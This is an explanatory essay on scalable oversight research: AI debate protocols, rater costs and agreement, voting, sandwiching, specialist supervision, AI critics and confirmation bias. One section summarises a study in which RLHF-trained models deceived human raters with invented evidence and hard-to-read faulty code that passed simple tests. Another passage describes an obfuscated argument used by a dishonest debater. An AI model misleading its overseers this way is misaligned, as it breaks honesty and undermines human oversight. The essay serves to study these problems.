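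One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many, and correctly says that 41,538 of them are below half a million. This commits her to 36,961 in the upper half, where there are really 36,960, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to split that count, and Bob again points to the half with the error. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

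The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

With the same idealised debaters, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with $s$ steps, each a simple logical operation, the number of bits the judge has to read is at most

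$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

The logarithm is the number of bits the judge reads to find the step Bob is pointing to, and the other three bits are that step's result and its two inputs. The judge reads about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps, and about 43 for one with a trillion. But reading a bit is not the same as making a human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would require so little of the judge, and what happens when the judge has to consult human values.

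*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), by three of the same researchers, had already addressed some of these assumptions. It limits the honest debater to polynomial time and treats human judgment as something the judge can consult but can't look inside. Its example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. One model drafts the contract and writes a full justification, another points to a passage it thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that passage. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the contract is.

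The amount of human feedback can be constant and still be large. If raters disagree, Alice has to state how likely a rater is to accept a given step, and the judge polls raters to check that she is about right. This version also assumes that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to individual judgments. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most $K$ points, and the size of the poll grows with $K^2$. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, the poll would need about 20 million judgments. Constants in proofs like this are often far larger than they need to be, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, so this figure doesn't estimate how many judgments would be needed in practice. The theorem is about how the effort grows, but a developer would also need to know how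 large it is to begin with.

The method also requires debaters that can predict human judgments very accurately, and a complete argument that people could check given enough time. So it addresses the 2016 problem, but helps much less with a flood-barrier design that no engineer could follow even after a year of study.

Writing out a complete argument can be a huge job. In recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example, Alice gives details only for the part that Bob challenges. This saves work, but a dishonest debater can exploit it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two big primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but it doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he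 can't show the judge the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by changing Bob's job. He now only has to estimate the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice earns rewards by picking a claim where his estimate is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice has no good way to tell which estimates are too high or too low.

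Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice if she divides each problem into a few parts, but the amount he needs rises exponentially with the number of parts. For honest arguments to win, Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion correctly, and the argument must be stable, which means that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If two-thirds did, serious flaws in a few of them won't change the answer. A correct argument that depends on every detail may lose, but a dishonest Alice gains no advantage from making an unstable one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an incorrect definition of stability in an earlier version.

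Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on having two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. Their method uses a single untrusted model and spot checks by the judge. It works if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the judgments wrong. Assuming the model has limited computing power, one version needs on the order of 100 checks when the conclusion can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgments, however many judgments the full task involves.

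Spot checks don't reduce the judge's work when the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, because the judge would then have to check them all. They would probably help with the question about the drug, since one misread study seldom changes what most studies found. They wouldn't help with a contract that could fail because of one comma, and a judge with only one model to question might have to read the whole contract.

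## What can a group of people add to one person's cheap feedback?

The second difference Krueger suggests is expense. Scalable oversight, in the 2016 sense, is a problem only when a sound evaluation costs too much to repeat. Super-human feedback could be worth having even when a rater answers in seconds for less than a dollar, if something can improve on that answer. A team of people is the simplest way to try, since anyone who can hire one rater can usually hire three.

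### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on training reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. That project had fewer than 20 trained raters, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Simpler judgments cost even less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers earning £9 an hour labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about eight cents per label.

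AI feedback is cheaper than any of these. Lambert puts the cost of a label from a frontier model at less than a cent. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. One human label cost nearly as much as 80 from the model.

None of these sources gives a separate price for an expert's label, but the cost depends mostly on time. If the rater of the flood summaries earns $30 an hour, a two-minute pick costs $1 and the two-hour check costs $60. A flood engineer who charges $150 an hour would charge $300 for the same check. These hourly rates are invented. Experts can also be hard to get. According to Lambert, developers have to book mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead.

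A price per label leaves out the labels that a developer throws away. Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor that costs around $500,000 and delivers data every week for six weeks, and expects the early batches to contain more unusable data than the later ones. Buying more labels of doubtful quality may not help. The Skywork team added 12 million uncurated comparisons to its initial data and saw almost no improvement. A developer who already has plenty of $1 labels may therefore have good reason to pay for better ones.

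### How often raters agree

Agreement rates for the data behind current commercial models are hard to find, and Lambert calls collecting human preferences one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. In Stiennon and colleagues' older summarization project, even the researchers, who had thought hard about what makes a good summary, disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the summary pairs.

An early study suggested that a group of non-experts could make up for this kind of disagreement. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to label text that experts had already labelled. They collected ten labels for every item in five tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each. GPT-5.2 cost roughly the same per label in the hate-speech study 18 years later.

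In one task, workers rated how much anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise a news headline expressed, and how positive or negative it was. Snow and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. Across the six emotions, an expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' ratings, compared with 0.42 for a single worker's. When several workers' ratings were averaged, it took four workers on average to match one expert across all seven ratings. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and for fear even ten workers fell slightly short.

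The other tasks had answers that were more clearly right or wrong. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, a majority vote of ten agreed with the reference labels 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other 91% and 96% of the time on different parts of the same dataset. In another task, workers decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their vote differed from the experts' label in only one of 177 passages. In that passage, the experts' label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and the workers chose the correct answer by nine votes to one.

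That mistake shows a risk of using expert agreement as the standard, since the group's correct answer was marked wrong until someone checked it. The study also tested the labels as training data, and for emotions in headlines, systems trained on the workers' labels could do as well as systems trained on the experts'. But workers in these tasks only had to judge what a text says or expresses, and a preference label also has to capture what somebody wants.

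### Noise, bias and majority votes

Voting works well when raters make different mistakes. Suppose each rater picks the better of two summaries with probability $p$, and one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. With an odd number of raters, $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum covers every way more than half of the raters can be right. If $p$ is 0.7, all three of three raters are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with enough raters it is almost always right.

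Now suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse summary is the more confident one, and it fools everybody. On the other pairs, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. One rater still has an accuracy of $0.8 \times 0.875 = 70\%$, so nobody could distinguish the two situations by scoring a single rater. But a vote improves much less. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

| Number of raters | Independent mistakes | Shared flaw on 20% of pairs |
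|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |

The right-hand column never passes 80%, however many raters the developer hires. Adding raters averages out noise, which varies from rater to rater, but not a bias they all share. In the second case, the extra raters remove nearly all the noise, but everyone still picks the confident summary on the remaining 20% of pairs.

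High agreement can make this worse, because it looks like a sign of quality. Two raters who make independent mistakes agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of pairs. Two raters who share the flaw agree in 82.5% of pairs, although they are no more accurate. A developer who kept the raters who agreed most would keep the biased ones. The agreement between hired raters and researchers in the summary project is more reassuring, because the researchers knew what they were looking for, though they could have had blind spots too.

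Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI feedback is the opposite. If so, several people's votes should improve a label more than several votes from the same model. But human data is only relatively low in bias. Lambert lists biases that affect it, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and whatever comes at the beginning of an answer. Many of these are ordinary human reactions, so the instructions to raters may never mention them.

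Votes also use up the oversight budget. The developer's 30,000 two-minute picks can cover 30,000 different pairs, or 6,000 pairs with five votes each. Covering more pairs may well be better for training, because the reward model already averages out some noise by learning from many similar comparisons. Voting makes more sense for a small test set, where each wrong verdict matters.

For the flood summaries, a vote could make the feedback worse. If only one of five raters has read the chapter on dams, the other four may outvote the one person who knows the answer. A team in Krueger's sense would do better to discuss the summaries, or at least to give more weight to members who have good reason to be sure.

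### A confidence-weighted vote in 2022

Bowman and colleagues used weights of this kind in their sandwiching experiment, which compared individuals, groups, and people with an AI assistant on the same tasks. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to be helpful in chat. It was far weaker than current assistants, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between individuals and groups still matters.

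The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten participants and paid them at least $20 an hour. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialised knowledge. The other five did the five-minute reading task, answering multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY benchmark about stories of around 5,000 words. Each participant first answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different 100 without the model or any other resource. They received no bonus for correct answers, but the researchers thought they all made a serious effort.

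The researchers simplified the original plan for sandwiching in two ways. Participants could question the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question. This helped participants learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but nobody overseeing a more capable system would have an answer key. Seeing the answers seems to have taught participants little about the material, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average from the first half of the questions to the second.

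Participants gave each answer one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. The researchers split the remaining probability equally among the other options, multiplied each option's probabilities across participants, and picked the option with the highest product. If two people choose A with 42% confidence, one chooses B with 80%, and a fourth guesses, a simple vote could favor A. Under this method, B wins by about 2.5 to 1, and the guesser has no effect.

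| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five answered questions first | 61.9% | Not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
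| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The MMLU estimate in the last row is for a hypothetical committee of experts. The QuALITY estimate comes from people who had no time limit, so "expert" here means only someone who has read the story.

Without the model, voting added nearly nine percentage points on MMLU but only 1.4 on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from what the participants lacked. MMLU covers many subjects, so one person may know some law and another some biology. Their confidence ratings were also useful for weighting the votes, because on average they were only about six points away from actual accuracy. On QuALITY, everyone lacked time to read the story. Their confidence averaged only 38%, well below their accuracy, and was off by about 17 points, so it was much less useful for weighting the votes.

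A rough calculation supports this. If four people's mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, and every question were equally hard, a simple vote would reach about 74% on MMLU and 62% on QuALITY. The actual votes fell short by about 8 and 12 points, so several people seem to have missed the same questions, more so on QuALITY. With only 100 questions, each vote's accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so the exact sizes of these shortfalls are uncertain.

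With the model's help, the pattern reversed, and voting added nine points on QuALITY but fewer than three on MMLU. Participants working on the stories often asked the model to quote the relevant passage and then searched for it in the text, so different people could find and check different evidence. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and facts, or restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, but they had few ways to check what the model told them. Some accepted plausible false claims, and voting can't correct a mistake if all four people believe the same false claim. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence, it was right 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

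On QuALITY, giving one person the model also improved accuracy more than adding three people, and for much less money. At $20 an hour, five minutes of one person's time costs about $1.67. Four people without the model would cost $6.67 per question and get 50.0% right, while one person with the model would cost $1.67, plus a small amount for computing, and get 76.8% right.

### The participants who needed no help

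The scores in the table leave out two of the ten participants. One answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly without help, and another answered 89% of the QuALITY questions correctly, even with the time limit. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with them, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Both beat the model's best score, so they didn't fit sandwiching's assumption that participants lack something the model can supply. Excluding them for that reason was reasonable, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

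Including these two participants would raise the unaided averages to about 62.6% and 56.7%, still well below the average with assistance. But Krueger's baseline is a single person, not an average. A typical person with the model looks clearly super-human compared with one of the other eight participants, but not compared with either of these two. Even the weighted vote of four people with the model, at 78.0% and 86.0%, scored lower than they did.

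This suggests a cheaper way to improve feedback than either voting or assistance. A developer could give the five people a short test and send all the questions to whoever scores best. If that person's score held up, this would give 84% on MMLU for the price of one rater. It wouldn't be super-human feedback for the person chosen, because it would only be their unaided judgment, but that may not matter to a developer who only wants accurate labels.

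### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Choosing the best person doesn't help when nobody in the group can answer the question. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider tasks that span several specialties. A cardiologist may be unable to say what disease a patient has but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from answers like these, without anyone knowing the right answer.

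Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer falls in that person's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out only that specialist's answer.

Suppose the AI system is right in a proportion $A$ of cases. When it is right, its answer can't be the one that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, there is a $1/(K-1)$ chance that it chose the ruled-out answer, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. The proportion of cases in which the system avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

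$$q = A + (1-A)\left(1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\right) = \frac{A+K-2}{K-1}$$

Solving for $A$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

For example, suppose there are four possible diseases, and in each of 1,000 cases a specialist ruled out one of them without making a diagnosis. The system chose the ruled-out disease in 100 of these cases, so $\hat{q}$ is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$.

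Each "no" carries less information than a full diagnosis, so the researchers need more of them. To match the precision of $n_o$ ordinary labels, they need

$$n_c = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n_o$$

With four diseases and a system that is right 70% of the time, the ratio is just under four specialist answers for every full diagnosis. That could save time if a "no" takes a minute and a diagnosis takes a week. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, the ratio is 71 answers for every ordinary label.

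Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard benchmarks, where the system's actual score was known. On four-option medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.67% for GPT-5-nano, whose score on the full set was 92.66%. The closeness of that match was partly luck, since the typical error was about 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the same number of ordinary labels. On ten-option questions, the typical error was about eight points. In most tests, combining the estimates from both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, gave a smaller error than either estimate alone.

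The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the task was to pick a company's industry from 16 options. The model's accuracy was 19% when measured with ordinary labels, but the estimate from complementary labels was 11%, with a typical error of more than 16 points. For this task, the formula requires 71 times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones, and the researchers had only 15 times as many.

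They also used the estimate to guide two programs that search for better ways to organise a language model's work, such as having it draft several answers and choose between them. The resulting systems outperformed hand-made designs on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. The researchers tried both $\hat{q}$ and the corrected estimate as the score for each search and reported whichever worked better, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than if they had chosen one in advance.

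This is the kind of super-human feedback Krueger suggested a team of humans could give, because the group helps improve a system on a task that no member can judge alone, and no AI system advises them. So far it has worked only in simulation. Yin and colleagues took the specialists' answers from the benchmarks' answer keys, so no real cardiologist took part and the simulated specialists were never wrong.

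Real mistakes by specialists could distort the estimate a great deal, because the formula multiplies them. If a system is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, and 2% of the answers that specialists rule out are correct, its estimated accuracy would fall to about 85%. Adding more specialists wouldn't correct this if they all tended to rule out the same unusual cases. Yin and colleagues leave the problems of biased answers, uncertain answers and overlaps between fields for later work.

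The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer, though Yin and colleagues think some open-ended work could be put in this form. When a large software service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can rule out their own. The method seems harder to apply to a flood-barrier design. A hydrologist, a structural engineer and an ecologist could each reject designs that fail in their own field, but several very different designs might pass all three reviews, and the choice between them would depend on what the town wanted.

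## Can AI assistance improve feedback that people already give cheaply?

An AI assistant might improve feedback even when each label costs only a dollar. Adding raters can't correct a mistake that they all make, such as trusting a confident claim that nobody has time to check, but an assistant that looks up the claim might. But people may also believe the assistant when it is wrong.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

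Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how much a model can gain from raters' mistakes. They used programming problems and two-option versions of questions from the QuALITY reading benchmark, all with known answers. People judged small language models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers saw the story, the model's answer and an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

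During training, the reward approximated human judgment instead of measuring correctness. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
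|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the raters in the first row made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters hadn't become lazier. But the trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

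These figures may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the review, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they still say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in practice.

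So the table is poor evidence of how large the effect is under ordinary RLHF. There is other evidence that raters have tastes a model could exploit. Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long, or that agreed with the user. In another study, a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. These models are old and weak by current standards, but the raters' tastes don't depend on the model, and a more capable model should be at least as good at satisfying them.

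### A critic for code reviewers

Saunders and colleagues, whose raters missed many errors in summaries, also trained language models to criticise the summaries. Elasky and colleagues report that the critiques helped people find flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were also harder to criticise.

OpenAI tried the same idea on real work for ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code. People can't easily judge a critique if they can't find the bugs themselves, so OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and trained CriticGPT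 against it.

For comparison, contractors from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. On code with errors a model had made naturally, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved. The researchers expect some people could beat the models.

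CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did. It reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial problems, and critiques that caught more real bugs tended to contain more of both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between real bugs and false alarms with a setting that favoured longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best labels for training.

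Contractors wrote substantially more thorough critiques when they started from a draft by CriticGPT than when they worked alone. With the draft, they raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than unaided contractors. They mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors' main contribution was to remove some of its mistakes.

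McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on feedback that is cheaper than a 50-minute code review. They ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

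The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show a fourfold improvement. The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged half of the "flawless" answers, reviewers would have found serious problems in 12% of the total, twice what a second opinion found. If it flagged a quarter, they would have found problems in 6%, and a second opinion on every answer would have done just as well. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to reviewers with and without the critiques, and have someone check thoroughly who was right.

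In either case, reviewers found four times as many problems per review. This saves labour, much like the active requests for labels that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, and it doesn't require anyone to judge better. Some of the gain probably did come from better judgment, since reviewers were reading about problems they might have overlooked. A developer benefits from both the saved labour and the better judgment, but we can't tell from the 24% how much each contributed.

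McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved labels, because running separate training projects with and without the critic would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that it might not, because a critic may remove some human biases and introduce others. If one critic advises every rater, its mistakes will recur throughout the data, whereas different people's mistakes would partly cancel out.

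### When people know the model's answer

An assistant is most useful when it changes a person's mind in the right cases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of whether people can tell which cases those are when they know that a model is usually correct. The questions each had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model answered three-quarters of them correctly, so a participant could score 75% by always agreeing with it.

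In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Participants averaged 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, a large improvement but significantly below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants who read both arguments did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, which is encouraging for debate, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

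Some participants noticed that the model's replies contradicted each other. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model had given the wrong answer when asked directly. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, worked out the answer from several of the model's replies, or both. In another 20, the model's replies during the conversation had supported the correct answer. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it would work badly against a model that was consistently wrong.

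The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they could research to check its answer. Those with the list averaged 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the first 67 participants, people with the list did significantly worse. The other 39 showed no such disadvantage, after the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer.

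The list may have been bad, since experts thought that only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But research didn't protect participants from the model's mistakes either. After 20 minutes online, they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some of the model's claims and took this as support for its conclusion. A rater checking the flood summaries could make the same mistake by confirming the dam's height, its cost and the name of the river without checking whether the report had rejected the dam.

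Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them at random. Still, there is no sign that seeing GPT-4's answers helped people score higher on this group of questions.

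Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the chat-assistance experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model had clearly done better than people without one. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy works while people know some answers that the model gets wrong, and it will work less well as models improve.

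### One critique for a weaker judge

AI judges can also fail to check what an assistant tells them. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with unopposed arguments on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. It could only help by pointing out something that the judge might have worked out alone.

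Debate improved the labels in three of the five model pairings, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to about 7.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. The proportion of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, approving a wrong answer is usually the worse mistake because it rewards the model for faulty reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

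In the three pairings that improved, judges who saw a critic worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. In a pairing that didn't improve, the gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This reliance on the critic resembles what happened to the people in the confirmation-bias studies, though a language model may rely on it for quite different reasons.

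A full debate was unnecessary because a single critique produced nearly all of the gain. In the pairings that improved, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Using a second model to argue for its own answer, instead of a critic, didn't close the gap on the programming problems. So the cheapest useful kind of assistance may be one independent critique that the judge then checks. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

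No people acted as judges, and nobody trained a model on the resulting labels. It is an open question whether one critique would help as much with a short story or a summary, which no program can mark.

### Cheaper labels or better ones?

A developer can also replace the rater with an AI system. If its labels are as good as a person's and cost a tenth of a cent each, this saves a lot of money but doesn't improve the feedback. For this to count as super-human feedback, the developer would have to aim for labels better than the person's.

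It's hard to tell from the finished model which of these has happened. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) started with about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. They trained OPT-125M, a tiny language model, on half of the human labels and had it label the other half. They then trained larger models on its labels, and copies of those models on the human labels for the same pairs. A separate reward model, which they called the gold model, scored the results.

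| Model in training | Score with human labels | Score with OPT-125M's labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.63 | 4.84 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.39 | 5.59 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.19 | 6.65 |
| OPT-13B | 6.69 | 6.91 |

Models trained on OPT-125M's labels scored slightly higher than models trained on human labels at every size. They also scored higher than models trained on GPT-4's labels, the smallest of which scored 4.52, though GPT-4 had only a prompt and no training on the human labels. When GPT-4 compared replies from models trained on OPT-125M's labels with replies from models trained on human labels, the result was close to a tie. Tao and Li conclude that feedback from a weak model can match or even exceed human feedback.

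The labels themselves tell a different story. OPT-125M agreed with the human label on 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the gold model preferred OPT-125M's choice only 44.3% of the time. Suppose two sources of labels disagree on a proportion $d$ of pairs, and the new source is right in a proportion $a$ of those disagreements. Since one of them must be right each time, switching to the new source changes accuracy by

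$$\Delta = d\,(2a - 1)$$

Here that gives $0.394 \times (2 \times 0.443 - 1) \approx -0.045$. Judged against the gold model, OPT-125M would get four or five more labels wrong in every 100 than the human raters did. Tao and Li found that its errors were mostly on pairs where the two replies were about equally good, which may be why the models trained on its labels did well anyway.

But the gold model isn't the right standard for super-human feedback. In one pair, the user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One reply lists kale, broccoli and a few others, while the other asks whether the user means health benefits or, more specifically, nutrients. The human rater preferred the question. OPT-125M chose the list, and the gold model also scored it higher, 6.82 to 3.25. Tao and Li count this as a case where the weak model chose the better reply. They may be right, but someone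 who likes assistants to ask before answering would disagree, and a higher score from another model wouldn't change their mind.

The same formula suggests a better test. H labels some pairs alone, and an assistant (or H with an assistant) labels them again. H then thoroughly evaluates only the pairs on which the two labels disagree, preferably without knowing the source of each label. If this evaluation favors the new label in more than half of these pairs, the new labels are better than the ones H made alone. With 500 pairs of flood summaries and 100 disagreements, this would take 200 hours at two hours per pair, instead of 1,000 hours for all 500. The test would still miss any mistake that both sets of labels share.

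A model like OPT-125M could pass this test in principle. It learns from many people's labels, so it can average out their noise much as a vote does, and might then be a better guide to what H wants than H's own hurried choice. But it would reproduce any biases the raters share, and any shared tastes that differ from H's.

Tao and Li's results are better evidence for scalable oversight in the 2016 sense. When they gave OPT-125M only one-sixteenth of the human labels, or about 6,000, the model trained on its feedback scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for a model trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs. A small amount of human judgment produced almost the same score as a large amount, though the judgment was no better.

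### Krueger's case for unaided judgment

In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, Krueger asks whether people should build AI systems whose work they need help to judge. He would prefer AI systems to do simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge alone or with conventional tools, and he wants broad agreement against building anything as ambitious as an AI CEO. For these reasons, scalable oversight research looked to him mostly like capabilities work. He accepts that others may do this research anyway, but warns that this excuse can stop being true when one person's choice would change what everyone else considers acceptable.

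Krueger's preferred tasks are those that people feel able to judge, but that feeling can be mistaken. Wen and colleagues' raters presumably felt able to judge a short argument about a story, and the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers as flawless felt able to judge those too. If people are often wrong about what they can judge, these tasks may also need AI assistance.

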